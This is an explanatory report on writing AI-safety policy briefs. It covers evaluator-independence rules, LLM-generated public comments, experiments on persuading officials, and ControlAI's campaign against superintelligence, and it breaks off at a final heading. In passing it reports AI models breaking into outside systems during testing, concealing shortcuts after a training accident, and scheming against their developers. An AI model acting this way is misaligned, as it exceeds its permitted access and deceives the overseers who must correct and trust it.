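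Critics can reply that a large company may welcome even a binding duty if smaller rivals find it harder to meet. A revenue threshold like California's only partly addresses this reasonable suspicion, because a growing company will eventually exceed the threshold. To judge whether safety language serves industry, an official has to ask of each proposal who writes the test, who pays for it and who can enforce the result. A comment that answers those questions and discloses any funding from a developer gives a suspicious official something to check.

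### An independent-evaluation requirement as a comment

Suppose that Congress requires independent testing, as the legislative brief asked, but doesn't say who assigns the evaluator, and that the Commerce Department then proposes a rule under which each developer chooses its own. A short comment might read:

> We ask the Department to change proposed section 12(b), which lets a developer choose and pay its evaluator. Under section 4 of the Act, the Department must require "independent evaluation", and an evaluator that needs the developer's next contract is not independent in the ordinary meaning of the word. The Department asked who should choose the evaluator in question 7 of its notice, so it can make this change without a new proposal. The section should read, "The Department shall assign an evaluator from its approved list. The developer shall pay the fee to the Department, which shall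 pay the evaluator." In 2026 Anthropic's own search missed a case of its models breaking into an outside system, which the company found only while assembling records for an outside evaluator. This is one company's experience, and we know of no study comparing assigned evaluators with chosen ones. Thirty evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $60 million under either version of the rule. Assigning evaluators would also require about ten more officials, at a total cost of $2 million a year. The change would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.2 percentage points. Publishing evaluators' fees would cost less, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please developers. Using only government testers would remove that incentive, but the Department may not have enough staff. If the Department cannot assign every evaluator at first, it should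 start with each developer's most capable model.

The quotation from the Act matters most because a court would start there. The admission about missing data protects the author, since a developer's lawyers would find the gap anyway and the agency could not safely rely on an overstated claim. The same admission would weaken a speech in Parliament.

The cost paragraph uses a break-even calculation, which divides the cost of a measure by the loss it might prevent. White House guidance recommends this method when an agency cannot quantify important benefits. The calculation can also show that a case is weak. At $60 million a year, the whole evaluation requirement would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by six percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect. For a $50 billion incident, a cut of 0.12 points would be enough. The case for the requirement therefore depends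 on rare and very large losses, and the author should say so before an opponent does.

### When AI writes the comments

AI models can now write a competent comment in seconds, which helps small groups that can't afford a lawyer. Spangher and colleagues gave GPT and Llama models 558 real proposals, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. Between 65% and 82% of the models' styles and types of argument matched those of human commenters, but only 18% to 30% of their specific claims did.

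About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of human claims. It opposed a proposal in 5% of its claims, against 30% for people, and almost never argued from experience. Most models agreed most with government or industry commenters and least with labour unions. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance more than its arguments, but giving GPT-5 facts from other comments raised the share of its claims that matched a human's from 18% to 25%.

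The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so current systems may do better. But a model still won't have first-hand facts about a data centre or a developer's records unless the author supplies them.

Agencies have dealt with huge numbers of comments before. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million on internet regulation in 2017, many of them from mass campaigns. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, later issued recommendations in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Software can easily group identical letters, but AI can word every letter differently, which will make them harder to sort. Thousands of reworded opinions still should not change many rules, because agencies do not count comments as votes.

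Long technical comments could cause more trouble, because an agency has to answer every significant point. The models that Spangher and colleagues tested commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a proposal, while human commenters together covered 46%. If a rule had 60 provisions and an official needed two hours to answer a point on each, a single comment that addressed them all could take 120 hours. A company that wanted to delay a rule could fill the record with such points for almost nothing.

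At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, which may be the only way to keep up with the volume. But a tool with the same tendencies as the tested models could misreport a nurse's account of a failed safeguard as a procedural objection. Officials could guard against this by having people read a random sample of the comments and compare it with the software's summary. An author can help by putting the most important fact and its source in the first paragraph, where an official or a program is likely to find them.

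## What do experiments show about whether briefs change minds or decisions?

Policymakers disagree about how useful briefs are. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) describes one survey in which 79% of respondents called briefs valuable. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, respondents ranked them among the least useful sources for work on national policy. Experiments give firmer evidence because researchers randomly choose who receives a brief, or which version they receive, and then compare the groups. A clear difference between the groups is probably due to the brief.

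Experiments mostly find small effects. The clearest changes in legislators' and mayors' behavior came after someone had talked to them, and documents sent alone had less effect.

### Beliefs

Beynon and colleagues tested a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition, in what they believed was the first experiment of its kind. *Exploring the impact of research communications*, from the Institute of Development Studies, reports that 807 of the more than 75,000 people invited took part. About 60% of the participants worked for aid organisations or other non-profits, so this was not a sample of legislators. Three groups read versions of the brief, and a fourth read one on a different subject.

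The brief's main message was that the evidence was thin. Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), and the researchers thought the right answers were 1 for crops bred to contain more nutrients and 2 for home gardens. After reading the brief, people who had started with no opinion gave average ratings of 1.9 for the crops and 2.0 for the gardens. Among people who already had an opinion, the average fell only from 2.7 to 2.4 for the crops and from 2.9 to 2.6 for the gardens. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the brief had helped some readers form an opinion, but found no evidence that it changed existing ones. Only 412 people answered the questions straight after reading and 233 answered three months later, too few to show whether the new opinions lasted.

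In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own area. The researchers then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved their guesses a good way towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs at all. Officials also gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to get the information. But the researchers measured the changes in the guesses within minutes, and replacing one number with another is probably easier than giving up a general view about what works.

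The officials gave larger studies more weight, though apparently not enough. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the officials gave its result only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs. If sample size alone determined a study's precision, they should have given it 10.9 times as much.

### Intentions to use or act on a brief

Two of the three nutrition briefs included an opinion piece, one of them under the name of a well-known expert. The opinion pieces made no clear difference to readers' beliefs, but they did affect what readers said they would do or had done, such as passing the message on. To check for boasting, the researchers also asked participants whether they knew of Anthony Sturman, a made-up nutrition expert.

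Stories did not clearly make officials more likely to say they were likely to use a brief in Dodson and colleagues' *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024), although advocates often advise authors to tell a story about one person. In the study, 331 elected local officials in the United States each read one of four briefs on using zoning rules to reduce obesity: a conventional summary in plain language, one with stories about people in two neighbourhoods, one that presented the risks with simple comparisons and pictures, and one that combined the stories with the risk figures. Overall, 42% of the officials said they were likely to use the brief, and no version did clearly better than the others.

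Of those who read the conventional summary, 58.5% agreed that the brief gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who read the stories. A story can hold a reader's attention without showing that a particular rule would help. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate experiment on childcare policies, in which fictional stories raised support among Democratic legislators and lowered it among Republicans. An author who wants both parties' votes should therefore test a story on readers from each before building a brief around it.

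Only about 4% of the officials whom Dodson and colleagues invited finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in policy research. Saying they were likely to use a brief also didn't commit them to using it.

### How officials weigh evidence

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment that the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, ran in November 2025 with 1,713 employees of US cities and counties. The researchers showed each employee four tables, each comparing two imaginary programmes, and asked which of the two they would recommend. The tables covered fifteen features, including the programme's result, cost and evaluation method. The researchers filled in every entry at random, so they could work out how much each feature affected the recommendation.

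| Difference between two otherwise similar programmes | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable political context instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Fits existing staff, budgets or programmes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of one that could easily be chance | 4.2 |
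| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2, which could itself be chance |

Officials should prefer a programme that works to one that does nothing, so the 28 points are not worrying in themselves. But brief writers should be concerned that the officials trusted a large effect just as much when it came from a focus group, in which participants only describe their experiences, as when it came from a randomised experiment.

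Spohn and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may explain this. When a programme had a large effect, officials also rated the research behind it as sounder (by about a third of a standard deviation) and more likely to apply elsewhere (by about a sixth), although nothing else in the description had changed. Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 3% is a drop of 50%, or three percentage points.

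The mayors in Hjort and colleagues' study did notice sample size, which seems to contradict this. They may have done so because they learned only each study's size and location, while the American officials had fifteen entries to read. If so, readers can take account of quality when a brief gives them little else to think about.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude about legislators. The researchers emailed about 228,000 people, and fewer than 1% responded. Only 2.5% of the respondents held elected office, and 71.5% were Democrats or leaned that way. Respondents also chose between invented programmes, which is easier than spending a real budget.

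Spohn and colleagues then used an AI model to check the contents of nearly 16,000 research documents and evaluations. About 88% described the evaluation method, roughly 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. A brief could supply the missing cost and political information without distorting the evidence by including a cost estimate and an accurate list of supporters.

### What legislators open and repeat

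Most people who receive a brief by email never open it. In spring 2021, Purtle and colleagues twice emailed more than 6,000 US state legislators a link to a one-page brief on child maltreatment. About 19% of offices opened the first email, 3.2% clicked on the link and 0.3% asked to speak to the researcher. An author who relies on email should put the finding and the request in the message.

The researchers also sent some legislators their own state's figures, some those figures with an estimate of what maltreatment cost the state, and the rest national figures. The version with the cost estimate had the highest opening rate for the first email, 22.8% compared with 18.5% for the national version. The increase came only from Democrats. Republicans opened the two versions at about the same rate, even though Republican legislators had told earlier researchers that they especially valued economic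 evidence.

The number of emails makes these differences look more certain than they are. Purtle and colleagues randomly assigned the versions by state, and legislators in the same state tend to behave alike. After the researchers accounted for this similarity, the advantage of the version with costs was no longer statistically significant. None of the versions led more people to click on the brief.

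Repeated emails may affect what legislators say in public. In Scott, Collier and colleagues' *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), researchers sent 3,034 state legislators on health committees up to 75 emails each during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In each email, a researcher linked to a short fact sheet and offered to answer questions. Legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19, such as references to data or risk factors, than the 1,016 who got none.

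The increase was small in absolute terms. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails led to 789 extra posts, or about a quarter of a post per legislator over sixteen months. If every legislator received all 75 emails, the researchers sent about 280 emails for each extra post. They counted key phrases and did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misused a statistic would also have counted.

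The same legislators wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new research. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 31%, but the ratio in its results is 0.31, which means a drop of 69%. Perhaps the fact sheets made the existing evidence look sufficient. An author who wants both a safety rule and money for more research should ask for the research explicitly.

### Bills and votes

A 2019 trial in Congress was closer to how advocacy groups work. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved 96 congressional offices. For half of them, staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a non-partisan programme, asked aides what they needed to know about child and family policy. They then arranged meetings with suitable researchers, who could supply briefs, testify or comment on draft bills. The other offices received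 publicly available research materials.

Over the following six months, 23.3% more of the programme offices than of the comparison offices introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research evidence. Aides in the programme also valued research 7% more as a way to understand an issue. They did not value it more as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position they already held.

Crowley and colleagues counted bills that contained research language, which could be just a clause calling for a study. They did not test whether the bills were better or whether more of them passed. The programme's staff did no lobbying, so the results don't show what happens when a visitor asks for a specific clause. The offices did have some influence over what they received, and a safety group could copy this by asking an aide which part of a frontier AI bill is causing trouble, then returning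 with a page on that part.

In Zelizer's (2018) experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, a staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed members one to one on randomly selected veterans' bills. The briefings raised the rate of cosponsorship, in which members add their names to a bill, by 60%. For a bill that 10% of members would normally cosponsor, that would mean an increase to 16%.

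One briefing criticized a bill for a drafting flaw. Members who received it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. One bill is limited evidence, but it suggests that the legislators responded to what the briefer told them and not just to the visit.

The briefings also widened disagreement, because they won over members already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. Information had the most effect when the briefer and the legislator were similar, and members trusted groups that included experts from different parties and ideologies. An outside group with a bill on frontier AI lacks the standing of a caucus's own staff, so Zelizer's figure is probably an upper limit on the effect it can expect. The group could increase its influence by giving the material to a trusted committee aide, who can brief the members.

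### Adopted policy

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Hjort and colleagues' second experiment. In 2016 they studied 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília. They invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that had raised tax payments in several randomised trials. A Brazilian instructor presented the findings and gave each attendee a printed brief to take home. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

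Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the comparison group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised adoption by about four percentage points (0.379 × 10.3), much less than attending did. An organisation that invited 100 mayors could expect about four more municipalities to adopt the policy, which is still a good result for a 45-minute talk. The smaller figure is the better one for budgeting, because a campaign cannot make people attend.

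The information also spread to tax officials in the municipalities. More than a year later, both they and the mayors had more accurate beliefs about the letters. Hjort and colleagues think the printed brief may have helped, because a mayor could hand it to a colleague. But they can't say how much of the effect came from the evidence. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a plain recommendation from the same trusted organisation might have worked as well.

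### What carries over to frontier AI

At least one experiment has tested messages about AI policy on legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed state legislators across the United States and reported in 2023 that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. They measured engagement by steps such as clicking on a link, which doesn't show whether a legislator would support a clause. Purtle and colleagues' work suggests that few people click at all.

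The results on unformed opinions probably apply to AI, if the question is narrow enough. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of elected local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. By late 2026, with three serious frontier bills before Congress and AI executives arguing in public, nearly all members must have some view on whether AI is dangerous. Many may still have no opinion on who should choose a developer's evaluator, so a brief has a better chance of influencing them on that question.

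Ease of adoption should matter for AI policy too. A mayor could send reminder letters without a new law, a large budget or a political fight. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is requiring developers to share test records they already keep, whereas a new licensing agency needs money, staff and votes. Hjort and colleagues warn that policies that cost more, or are more technical or politically sensitive, may not spread as readily.

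Their warning applies to most of what safety groups ask for, because companies with large lobbying budgets oppose much of it. None of these trials was designed to test what happens when an industry lobbyist answers a brief the following day. A reader who formed an opinion from one page may change it after hearing the lobbyist, so briefs on a contested bill could easily have smaller effects than those measured in the trials.

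The evidence on frontier AI safety requirements is also different. Researchers had tested reminder letters by sending them to real taxpayers and counting the payments, but nobody has randomly assigned independent evaluators to some frontier developers and compared how many catastrophes followed. A brief on loss of control has to rely on tests of present models and on forecasts, so it can't report a measured effect, which is the information the officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment cared about most.

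Local figures are also missing. In Dodson and colleagues' survey, 92% of officials called data about their own area important in deciding what to work on, but there is no county-level rate for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. An author could use a related local fact, such as a cyberattack on a hospital in the district, but should not imply that a frontier model caused it. The lack of local data may matter less than officials' answers suggest, because state figures did not increase the share of recipients who opened the email in Purtle and colleagues' trial, and Republicans opened it less often when it contained them.

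A better experiment on AI would be easy to start. A group that plans to meet 200 offices could pick 100 at random to meet first, then compare the two halves before meeting the rest. Campaigns that report how many of the lawmakers they met later signed a statement lack this comparison. But this design would detect only large effects. If 10% of offices would have supported a clause anyway, meetings would have to raise support to about 25% for the group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Detecting a four-point rise, like the one from an invitation in Brazil, would take more than 2,000 offices in each group, and Congress has 535 voting members. A null result from one legislature would therefore be weak evidence against small effects, which could still decide a close vote.

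### Readers reward large claims over sound ones

Someone writing a brief could use Spohn and colleagues' findings to mislead readers without stating anything false, by choosing the largest figure, expressing it as a percentage change and saying little about where it came from. For example, unmentioned shortcuts rose by 25 percentage points, or 225%, after Google's training accident. The second figure would probably impress more readers, although both describe the same run at one company.

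The temptation is especially strong in frontier AI, where the largest numbers are often the least certain. No experiment supports a forecast of millions of deaths, but if the halo effect extends to forecasts, the size of the number could make the reasoning look more rigorous. Opponents of regulation can use large numbers in the same way. For example, a trade association can cite a survey of its own members to claim that a bill would put half of a state's AI start-ups out of business.

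Some campaigners would argue for using the biggest number available because lives are at stake, their opponents exaggerate too, and a careful brief protects nobody if it is ignored. That argument has some merit when the danger is well established and only the wording is in question. It is much weaker when the evidence is uncertain, because the biggest number is just as persuasive when the claim is wrong, and few aides could tell the difference.

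Adding a caveat may not be enough. Spohn and colleagues' officials had the evaluation method in the same table as the result, and still gave a large effect full credit when the method was poor. Beynon and colleagues' readers, by contrast, had a brief whose main message was that the evidence was thin, and those without a prior opinion came away with fairly cautious ratings. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but together they suggest putting the strength of the evidence into the claim itself. Suppose that a small trial at one company found 80% fewer security failures after outside testing. An author might be tempted to write:

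> Independent testing cuts security failures by 80% (source: one company, 20 tests).

A fairer version would be:

> In a small trial at one company, outside testers helped reduce security failures. Nobody has repeated the trial, so we don't know how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

When strong research finds a large effect, the author can state it as a percentage change, provided the same sentence gives the starting and final figures. If a weak claim, stated more fairly, no longer seems to justify the request, the author should ask for something smaller, such as a funded trial at several companies, and leave the 80% figure out of the headline.

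## What have briefings of parliamentarians on AI risk achieved?

ControlAI's briefings in the UK Parliament have produced signatures, debates and two pieces of draft legislation, but no law so far. The campaign is the best-documented attempt to brief legislators on AI risk, mainly because its staff have written so much about it. Nearly all the figures therefore come from ControlAI or its allies. Unlike the experiments with mayors and state legislators, the campaign had no comparison group.

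### How the campaign worked

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began asking British parliamentarians for support in September 2024, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who led the work. She first looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so the team wrote to members it had never met and followed up repeatedly with those who didn't reply. Those who agreed got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two people. The team then asked them to sign a statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

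The statement first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent AI, which would endanger national and global security. Finally, it urges the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

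The sentence on extinction reports what other people have said, and the policy was already in the governing Labour Party's manifesto. A Labour MP could therefore sign without personally predicting extinction or asking for anything the party had not promised.

García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. She brought a list of the signatories of the original 2023 warning about extinction, because she thought an adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to make the claim alone. She also used a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Members often asked to keep the press articles she brought. To explain loss of control, she described an experiment on whether models scheme against their developers,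 and pointed to the safety checks on bridges, medicines and aircraft.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem. Since then, García Martínez has tried to name possible next steps earlier in briefings.

### What the signatures count

| Date | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians briefed; one in three signed |
| December 2025 | More than 100 supporters |
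| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures |

By May 2026, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign had signed after meeting the group, according to a comparison of campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. The rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. If it applied to all 160 or so meetings, they would account for about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from people who signed without needing a briefing. Emails from constituents brought in perhaps five to ten of those 47. Others may have followed colleagues, since García Martínez says that existing supporters began making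 introductions once there were 40 or 50 of them.

A conversion rate of nearly half is impressive for a subject that many members had barely considered. But the members who were briefed had agreed to a meeting, so the rate is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond.

Signatures slowed after December 2025. The campaign had about 23 supporters in May 2025 (one in three of 70 people) and gained roughly 11 a month until December, then about five a month until May 2026. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster, which may be true of speeches and questions. The members most likely to sign may have done so first. ControlAI had also begun to argue for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a harder request than the one in the statement.

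### From signatures to bills

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that covered superintelligence, one specifically on an international moratorium. The list of signatories also gave ControlAI possible sponsors, which was probably the list's most useful effect. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported the campaign, tabled NC12, the clause on emergency shutdown powers, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. It had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza's comparison appeared.

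On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The signatories, who included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, also asked him to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

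The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but backbenchers' bills very rarely become law. Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked separately what ministers were discussing with other governments. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that existing regulators would continue to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Two years after the campaign began, ministers had not adopted the binding rules on the most powerful models that it originally requested.

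Burnham's tone changed on 30 November, when he warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. It would include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

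The G20 proposal resembles what the 70 signatories had requested, and ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February. But Burnham attributed his concern to the government's AI Security Institute and his recent talks with the heads of AI companies. The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The campaign may have made it easier for a prime minister to talk about losing control of AI, since dozens of parliamentarians had already done so. On the published evidence, though, the institute's warning and the attack explain the timing better than the campaign does.

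He also stopped well short of what ControlAI wants. He did not propose a ban, and the amendment he promised to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerns whether the bill should cover government services, which is unrelated to NC12.

### Was the campaign unusually fast?

lgonza's comparison ranks ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians at or near the top of nine British campaigns. It looked at how many people each campaign signed up, how long this took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. The authors declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied some of the data, and the authors conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

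Monthly rates for the four campaigns that are easiest to compare give a less flattering picture:

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | All signatures per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
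| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour did and much more slowly than the other two. Its overall rate is high because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The 16-month period starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests to September. Counting from September makes the period 20 months and lowers the rate for MPs to 2.3 a month.

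Another figure in the comparison seems wrong. lgonza's post gives ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians as 8.9%, ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge organised by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The 125 signatories are 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of them sit elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster make up about 6.6%.

The paper's best argument is that ControlAI's cause was newer to Parliament. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate act and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge could draw on widespread hostility to the EU. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and they had to explain the problem before they could ask for anything. Matching Zero Hour's pace in those conditions is a real achievement, although the novelty scores are the paper's own.

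Signatures are still a weak measure of influence. The 412 MPs who backed the Big Ask did so by signing an early day motion, a formal statement that is very easy for MPs to support and that the Commons seldom debates. The campaign ended with a law, the Climate Change Act 2008, but it also had the support of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. Support can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers and peers, who can embarrass a government but rarely write its bills.

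The comparison also sets ControlAI's work against the industry's. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison acknowledges that these figures are not like for like. Companies concentrate on ministers, who must disclose such meetings, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who need not, so the disclosures cover most of the industry's work but almost none of ControlAI's. The figures also compare more than 50 organisations with one, and many of the industry's meetings may have concerned investment or data centres instead of safety rules.

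According to the same disclosures, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings on AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. A minister who hears that much more from one company will probably understand its problems better than anyone else's, though the meeting counts don't prove that Google got its way.

### Should a brief mention extinction?

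When ControlAI showed its draft statement to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez sometimes believed them. The campaign kept the word, and by December 2025 its supporters included a former AI minister and a former defence secretary, according to The Epoch Times.

The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign, but they may have been right that the word puts some people off. Slightly more than half of the people ControlAI met did not sign, and it never tried a version without the word. If dropping the word raised the signing rate from 48% to 62%, ControlAI would need about 200 briefings with the word and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

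García Martínez's main argument for stating the largest risk is honesty. She writes that advocates who believe humanity could die out help nobody by hiding it, and that members who hear that a group tells each party something different will stop trusting it. There is also a practical reason, because a request has to fit the danger described. A member who has heard only about stolen passwords will support better passwords but see no reason to ban a type of AI that does not exist yet. ControlAI will not support measures that leave the extinction risk untouched, such as a moratorium on data centres, so it needs to explain that risk to members.

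The case for starting with nearer harms is that officials act on them sooner. Each of the usual candidates has some evidence behind it, of varying quality:

- **Cyberattacks.** After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences, and promised to pass the cyber security bill. His worries about self-improving AI led to a proposal for international talks.
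- **Child safety and sexual images.** García Martínez herself reports that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and look more closely at AI. In September Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports, and it did so on human rights grounds.
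- **Biological misuse.** The evidence here is thinner. García Martínez carried an article on OpenAI's warning that its models increased the risk of misuse to create bioweapons, but she doesn't report how members reacted to it. In Congress, the subject has at least produced a bill, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act.

Starting with these harms has a cost too, because the law that follows may deal only with them, as the cyber security bill does.

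ControlAI's allies have moved some way towards the second approach in legal text. NC12 refers to national security and critical infrastructure, and Sobel's bill defines the systems it would ban by the serious damage they could do to the security of the United Kingdom. A court can at least begin to apply that test, but it would struggle to apply one based on the risk of extinction.

The dispute is easier to resolve for a particular clause than in general. A brief should lead with the harm that the clause would prevent. For a duty to report break-ins by models under test, that harm is a cyberattack, and the author can mention loss of control later. For a ban on superintelligence, the harm has to be loss of control and possibly extinction, since no smaller harm would justify the request. Leading with a cyberattack does not hide anything, as long as the author gives the same answer to everyone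 who asks about the larger risk.

It also matters that briefers attribute claims about AI risk to the people who make them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, tells members that researchers still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. An MP who has heard extinction presented as settled fact may feel misled after reading that. Briefers can avoid this by saying that named scientists fear extinction.

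### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI has used the same method in other countries with far fewer staff.

| | Canada | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One | About 1.2 full-time posts | One |
| Briefed | More than 120 MPs and senators in about nine months | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months | No separate figure |
| Request | An international ban on superintelligence | A global ban | An international ban |
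| Named supporters | 13, one of them signing for a whole party's MPs | No published list | One |

Canada is the most interesting case because hearings followed the briefings. ControlAI has appeared before two Senate committees and two House committees. One of its directors, Connor Leahy, raised human extinction in his opening statement to the Senate in April 2026. He also asked the House of Commons ethics committee to prevent the development of superintelligence in Canada. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), claims that the group's work led to the hearings.

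The witness list gives that claim some support, because it included many people from one school of thought, among them Miotti, two of his colleagues and several leaders of allied organisations. But Canadian MPs had many other reasons to study AI. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, describes them as engulfed by studies of its effects on different industries and groups. ControlAI probably influenced whom the committees heard more than whether they held hearings.

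The number of Canadian signatures also needs careful interpretation. ControlAI launched its statement in Canada with more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The list in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has 13 names, but one is an MP who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, and counting all of that party's MPs apparently makes up the difference. A party's decision to sign is politically valuable, perhaps more so than 20 separate signatures, but it does not show that briefings persuaded 20 people.

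In Canada, about 120 briefings yielded 12 individual supporters, a much lower rate than in Britain. Supporters of the Canadian statement back an international ban, whereas supporters of the British one backed regulation that the governing party had promised. The stronger request may explain the gap. However, more than 70 British parliamentarians later signed the letter backing a ban, after AI companies had disclosed several break-ins by their own models.

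In the United States, ControlAI reports its activity but has no list of legislators it has persuaded. It has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. The number of senders is smaller, judging by an earlier total of 160,000 messages in Britain and the United States, which came from about 30,000 people, or roughly five messages each. ControlAI has said that it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, but this doesn't show that it helped with Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams presented the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

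It is too early to judge what briefings have achieved in Germany. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has one named supporter and still calls on Canada to negotiate the treaty, so it is presumably a draft.

### What would show that a briefing caused later action?

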